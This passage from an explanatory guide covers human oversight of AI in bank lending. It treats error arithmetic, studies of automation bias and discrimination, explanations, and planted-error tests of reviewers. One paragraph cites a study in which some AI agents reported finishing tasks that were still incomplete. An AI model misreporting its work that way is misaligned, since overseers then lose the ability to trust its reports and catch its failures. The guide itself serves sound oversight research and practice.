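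Baum and colleagues also set out who should answer when something goes wrong. The overseer is at fault if she wrote a careless agenda or skipped the inspections. The provider must answer if the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda. If everyone did their job and harm occurred anyway, the overseer still owes the people affected an explanation, though she may not deserve blame. If she took the blame for everything the agent did, she would again be a moral crumple zone.

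The proposal is a philosophical argument, and nobody has yet shown that the method works in practice. It covers one person supervising one or more agents, but doesn't yet cover supervision by an institution or by several people, or agents that negotiate with each other, so a bank would have to work out much of the arrangement itself. Regular inspection takes time that the overseer may not have, and a detailed agenda can create an illusion of control if nobody compares it with what the agent did.

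The overseer also can't rely on the agent's own report of what it did. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to make live agents fail, and some agents reported finishing tasks that were still incomplete. A bank should check its own records of sent emails and closed files, not just the agent's summary.

They argue that oversight in advance is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, but doubt that current agents meet the conditions for it. They recommend postponing the use of any high-risk agent that doesn't meet them. Whether using such an agent anyway would also break Article 14 depends on the case. Until the bank can meet the conditions, it could let the agent request documents and prepare closures, and have an officer approve each closure before it takes effect.

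## Testing whether overseers catch errors

A bank may give its officers enough time, authority and information and still not know whether their reviews improve its decisions. Reviewers correct some of a system's mistakes, but they also overturn some correct decisions.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a credit model refuses 1,000 applicants, 80 of them wrongly, and officers review every refusal. The officers catch 45% of the errors and approve those applicants, but they also wrongly approve 5% of the applicants the model correctly refused.

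> errors left: 80 × 55% = 44
>
> errors added: 920 × 5% = 46
>
> total: 90

The model alone made 80 errors, so the officers added more errors than they removed, even though they caught nearly half of its mistakes and left 95% of its correct decisions alone. Correct refusals are so much more common than wrong ones that overriding a small share of them can cancel out the benefit of catching a much larger share of the wrong ones.

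Let e be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, c the catch rate and w the wrongful-override rate. Review removes c × e of the errors and adds w × (1 − e), so it reduces the total only if

> c × e > w × (1 − e)

Dividing both sides by e gives the break-even catch rate:

> w × (1 − e) ÷ e = 0.05 × 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 57.5%

The break-even rate rises quickly as the system improves. If officers always wrongly override 5% of correct decisions, it looks like this:

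| System's error rate | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 8% | 57.5% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 2% | Impossible: officers add 49 errors per 1,000 cases and can remove at most 20 |

This is a good reason to review flagged cases instead of all of them. Suppose the bank flags 200 of the 1,000 refusals, and these include 50 of the 80 errors. The break-even rate for those cases is only 15%. The same officers would catch about 22 errors and add about 8, cutting the bank's total from 80 to about 65.

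The calculation weights all errors equally, but their effects differ. A wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant, while a wrong override means lending to someone likely to default. If the bank considers a wrong refusal twice as serious, the break-even rate halves to about 29%, and officers who catch 45% are worth having. The bank should choose these weights before it tests anyone, and it should count harm to applicants as well as its own losses.

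### People and AI together

Experiments suggest that reviewers often do worse than the system they review. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

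| People and AI together, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever did better alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 |
| People alone, where they were better than the AI | +0.46 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They proposed this explanation after seeing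 the results, so it still needs testing.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the same analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so there was reason to hope the problem was fading. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI still did better than people alone (+0.53). But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may contain mistakes. The pattern is more convincing because it matches the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

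The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests a way to divide the work in lending. A loan officer is unlikely to estimate default risk better than a good model, but she can find out whether the model has the right data. The bank could ask her to check the records behind a refusal instead of reassessing the score.

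A bank can't simply remove the officers after a poor result, because the AI Act will require human oversight of credit scoring even if the model does better alone. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They consider detecting errors less demanding than having the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. An officer who prevents a few very damaging mistakes could meet their definition even if she doesn't reduce the total number of errors.

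### How many errors reviewers catch

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

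On these figures, very experienced readers would have corrected about 5.5 wrong suggestions over the last 40 mammograms and wrongly changed about 5 correct ones, so their review barely met the break-even condition. Inexperienced readers would have corrected 2.4 and wrongly changed 5.7. The suggestions were simulated and unusually often wrong, so this is only a rough guide to how radiologists perform with a real product.

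*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee MRI scans with and without AI. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI to automation bias. This is a share of the errors that remained, not the share of the AI's mistakes that clinicians accepted. Suppose clinicians make 100 errors alone and 22 with AI, 10 of them because they followed bad advice. Automation bias would account for 45% of their errors with AI, but the AI would still have prevented most of the errors they made alone. To decide whether the review works, a hospital would need to know how often clinicians catch the AI's mistakes and how often they override it when it is right.

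Catch rates also depend on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and, of the seven that counted, made four incorrect.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as confused digits | 82% |
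| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Reviewers could find a wrong digit by looking at the table, but they had to understand a rule to notice that it was broken. On another table, 79% of reviewers rejected a correct suggestion that took specialist knowledge to confirm. A bank that tests its officers only with obvious typing mistakes will therefore overestimate how well they review suggestions.

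Beck and colleagues also required half the reviewers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but overrode fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other reviewers, and the difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for reviewers' characteristics. If a system is rarely wrong, making it harder to override may help the bank more by preventing wrongful overrides than it hurts by letting errors through.

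A bonus for the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no meaningful difference. Among reviewers who had answered an earlier survey, those more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but rejected more correct suggestions. The study had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show whether the supposed AI helped or harmed accuracy overall.

People may also check a system less carefully when it is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which recruiters with higher-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. If this is common, the bank's officers would need a higher catch rate to break even with a better model, but would be likely to have a lower one.

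### Reviewing a system that discriminates

Discrimination is especially hard to catch in individual files. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre tested whether reviewers would correct it. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

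The "applicants" were 528 other people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Some worked without AI, while others had either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

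Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, while the generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Their own preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it.

Participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias. Yet the biased system changed whom participants chose. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that a bank's officers aren't influenced by the score, and an officer who overrides a fair model may be adding her own prejudice.

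The tasks were artificial and the payments small, so professionals might behave differently with real applicants. In interviews with 13 professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends providing that guidance, monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI, and giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases.

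### Warning people about bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning people that a model is biased reduces discrimination. In the study, 48 non-experts in the United States decided whether to grant parole. The researchers adapted the candidates' profiles from COMPAS records so that criminal history was unrelated to race or sex. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with a simulated AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

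Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, unsurprisingly, because the researchers made the recommendations right exactly half the time, so nobody could gain by following them. Someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. Participants agreed with it 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The published averages also imply that, without the chart, participants caught about 51% of the wrong recommendations and overrode 32% of the right ones. With it, they caught about 53% and overrode 34%. If the chart had any effect, it seems to have made people disagree with the AI slightly more often without making them better at knowing when to disagree.

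The main result was that participants treated groups more equally. For each person, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction. However, participants made a different number of decisions in each condition, and a person who decides only a few cases will often have a large gap by chance. The last column shows the average gap to expect from someone who is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race:

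| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| With AI and the chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the differing numbers. But chance alone would produce almost the same pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence that the warnings made anyone fairer. A bank that compares its officers with and without a new tool should give them the same number of cases each time.

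### When explanations help reviewers

An explanation can help an officer notice a mistake, but it can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people working with AI had larger gains over people working alone in studies that included explanations, though those studies may also have differed in other ways.

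Even if explanations caused those gains, they might not help people catch errors. If explanations only make people agree with the AI more often, people will accept more of its good advice and more of its mistakes, and their results will still improve wherever the AI is the better judge. Daish and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were more willing to accept AI advice that came with an explanation but were no more accurate.

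Explanations have also done little to protect people from bad systems. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they used deliberately biased AI. With explanations it was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In research described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

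In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme connected some of the words in a puzzle. Some had no AI, some had recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before deciding that the theme was there, and this shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation.

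Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change how much evidence people required, but it took them 49 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 29 with a simple recommendation. The lower threshold was not necessarily worse, because people without AI were very cautious to begin with. The result matters because two groups with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. For example, one team at a bank might wrongly approve more loans while another wrongly refuses more.

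Officers can also commit to a decision before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design in 2021, along with two others in which people had to wait for the AI's advice or ask to see it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped other people. A bank that introduces such a design should check whether officers still use it properly after a few months.

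Explanations are most likely to help when an officer can check them against something other than the AI. "Utilisation is 55%, based on one card with a €5,000 limit" lets the officer compare the record with Marta's bank statements and find the second card, whereas "Card utilisation lowered this score" gives her nothing to verify. The explanation must also accurately reflect how the model produced the score, or the officer may check the wrong record.

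There is still little synthesised evidence on which remedies work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* surveyed earlier reviews and found that they mostly recommended ways to reduce bias without assessing how well those methods worked.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green argues that oversight rules let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee government algorithms. These policies assume that people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong. According to Green, the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption, so the policies give the public a false sense of security.

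Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, would have had to defend automated fraud findings before issuing any.

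One reply is that human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine article says that people are often poor supervisors of AI, but it also describes successes, such as child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. It argues for mandatory tests of human oversight. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people improved on the AI in tasks where they were the better judges.

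It would also be a mistake to use Green's evidence to argue for removing people from decisions. Without a reviewer, nobody can consider a fact the model never had, such as Marta's second card. If an agency can't show that its oversight works, Green's approach would stop it from using the algorithm but would still let it employ the reviewer.

Green's demand for evidence is persuasive, and banks could adopt it without a new law. His requirement of democratic approval is harder to apply to banks, because he wrote about government agencies and a private lender has no obvious public body to ask. Testing also can't settle whether an algorithm is appropriate, since officers might catch 90% of a model's errors while the bank still uses data it has no right to consider.

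### A test with planted errors

A bank seldom knows which of its real refusals were wrong, so it should test officers with planted (or "seeded") errors, like those in their training exercises. The tester takes a complete file that the model would approve and removes a credit card from it so that the model refuses the applicant. The tester therefore knows the correct answer. The test must also include refusals that are clearly correct under the bank's own rules, to measure how often officers wrongly override the model.

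The planted errors should include difficult ones. The bank could use mistakes from successful appeals, and cases where the data are correct but the model uses them badly. It should report a separate catch rate for each type of error. Planted errors can reveal only the kinds of failure someone thought of, so the bank still needs to review random samples of real refusals.

Officers who know they are taking a test may try harder than usual, so the bank can tell them that it runs tests but not which files are tests. It could mix files for invented applicants into the ordinary queue, as long as it sends no letters and keeps the files out of its lending records. Errors should be about as rare as in real work, because an officer who finds one in every second file will look more carefully.

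Reviewing ten invented files a day, at 4 minutes each, would take 40 minutes of officers' time and produce 1,000 results in 100 working days. With 80 errors among them, the bank could measure a catch rate of 45% to within about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious failure but not a small change.

Comparing catch rates between groups takes more cases. With 40 errors in each of two groups, each catch rate would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points. To get within 5 points, the bank would need roughly 380 errors per group. It can use each file twice by making two versions that differ only in the applicant's sex or apparent ethnicity, and giving them to different officers. Suppose officers correct 120 of 200 wrongful refusals when the applicant is a man, but only 90 of 200 when the applicant is a woman. That gap is unlikely to be chance, and it means the review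 is discriminating even if the model is not. The bank should compare wrongful overrides in the same way.

Some officers should also assess the files without seeing the model's output. The bank can then compare the model alone, officers alone and the two together.

One round of testing is not enough, because people change how they use a system as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with this. They distinguish three effects:

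- The immediate effect is what changes when someone uses the system for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the difference between using it for the first time and using it after long experience.
- The skilling effect is how someone used to the system performs without it, compared with someone who never had it.

To measure all three, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some people to use the system throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. A small bank may have too few officers for this, but it can at least test those it has before launch, after a month, then every three months and after each major update. It should also occasionally test experienced officers without the score. If their judgement has deteriorated, the bank can't safely rely on them to take over when it pauses the model.

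The bank should decide in advance what result would make it stop. A reasonable set of rules, using the weights it chose for each kind of error, might be:

| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| Officers and model together do better than either alone | Continue, and repeat the test on schedule |
| Together they do better than officers alone but worse than the model alone | Keep the model, but change the review within a month, for example by limiting it to flagged cases and data checks, and test again |
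| Together they do worse than officers alone | Suspend the model and send applications to officers |
| Catch rates or wrongful overrides differ between groups by more than the agreed limit | Suspend automated refusals, have two officers independently assess each affected case without the score, and investigate |
| Officers miss most errors of a kind that could cause severe harm | Suspend the model for the cases where that error can occur |

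Someone other than the manager who depends on the model should approve these limits. If a catch rate is slightly below break-even in one small test, that may be due to chance, so the bank could collect more results before suspending the model. It should set a deadline for doing so, to avoid testing until it gets the answer it wants. After a suspension, the officers should have to pass the test again with new files, because they may remember the old ones.
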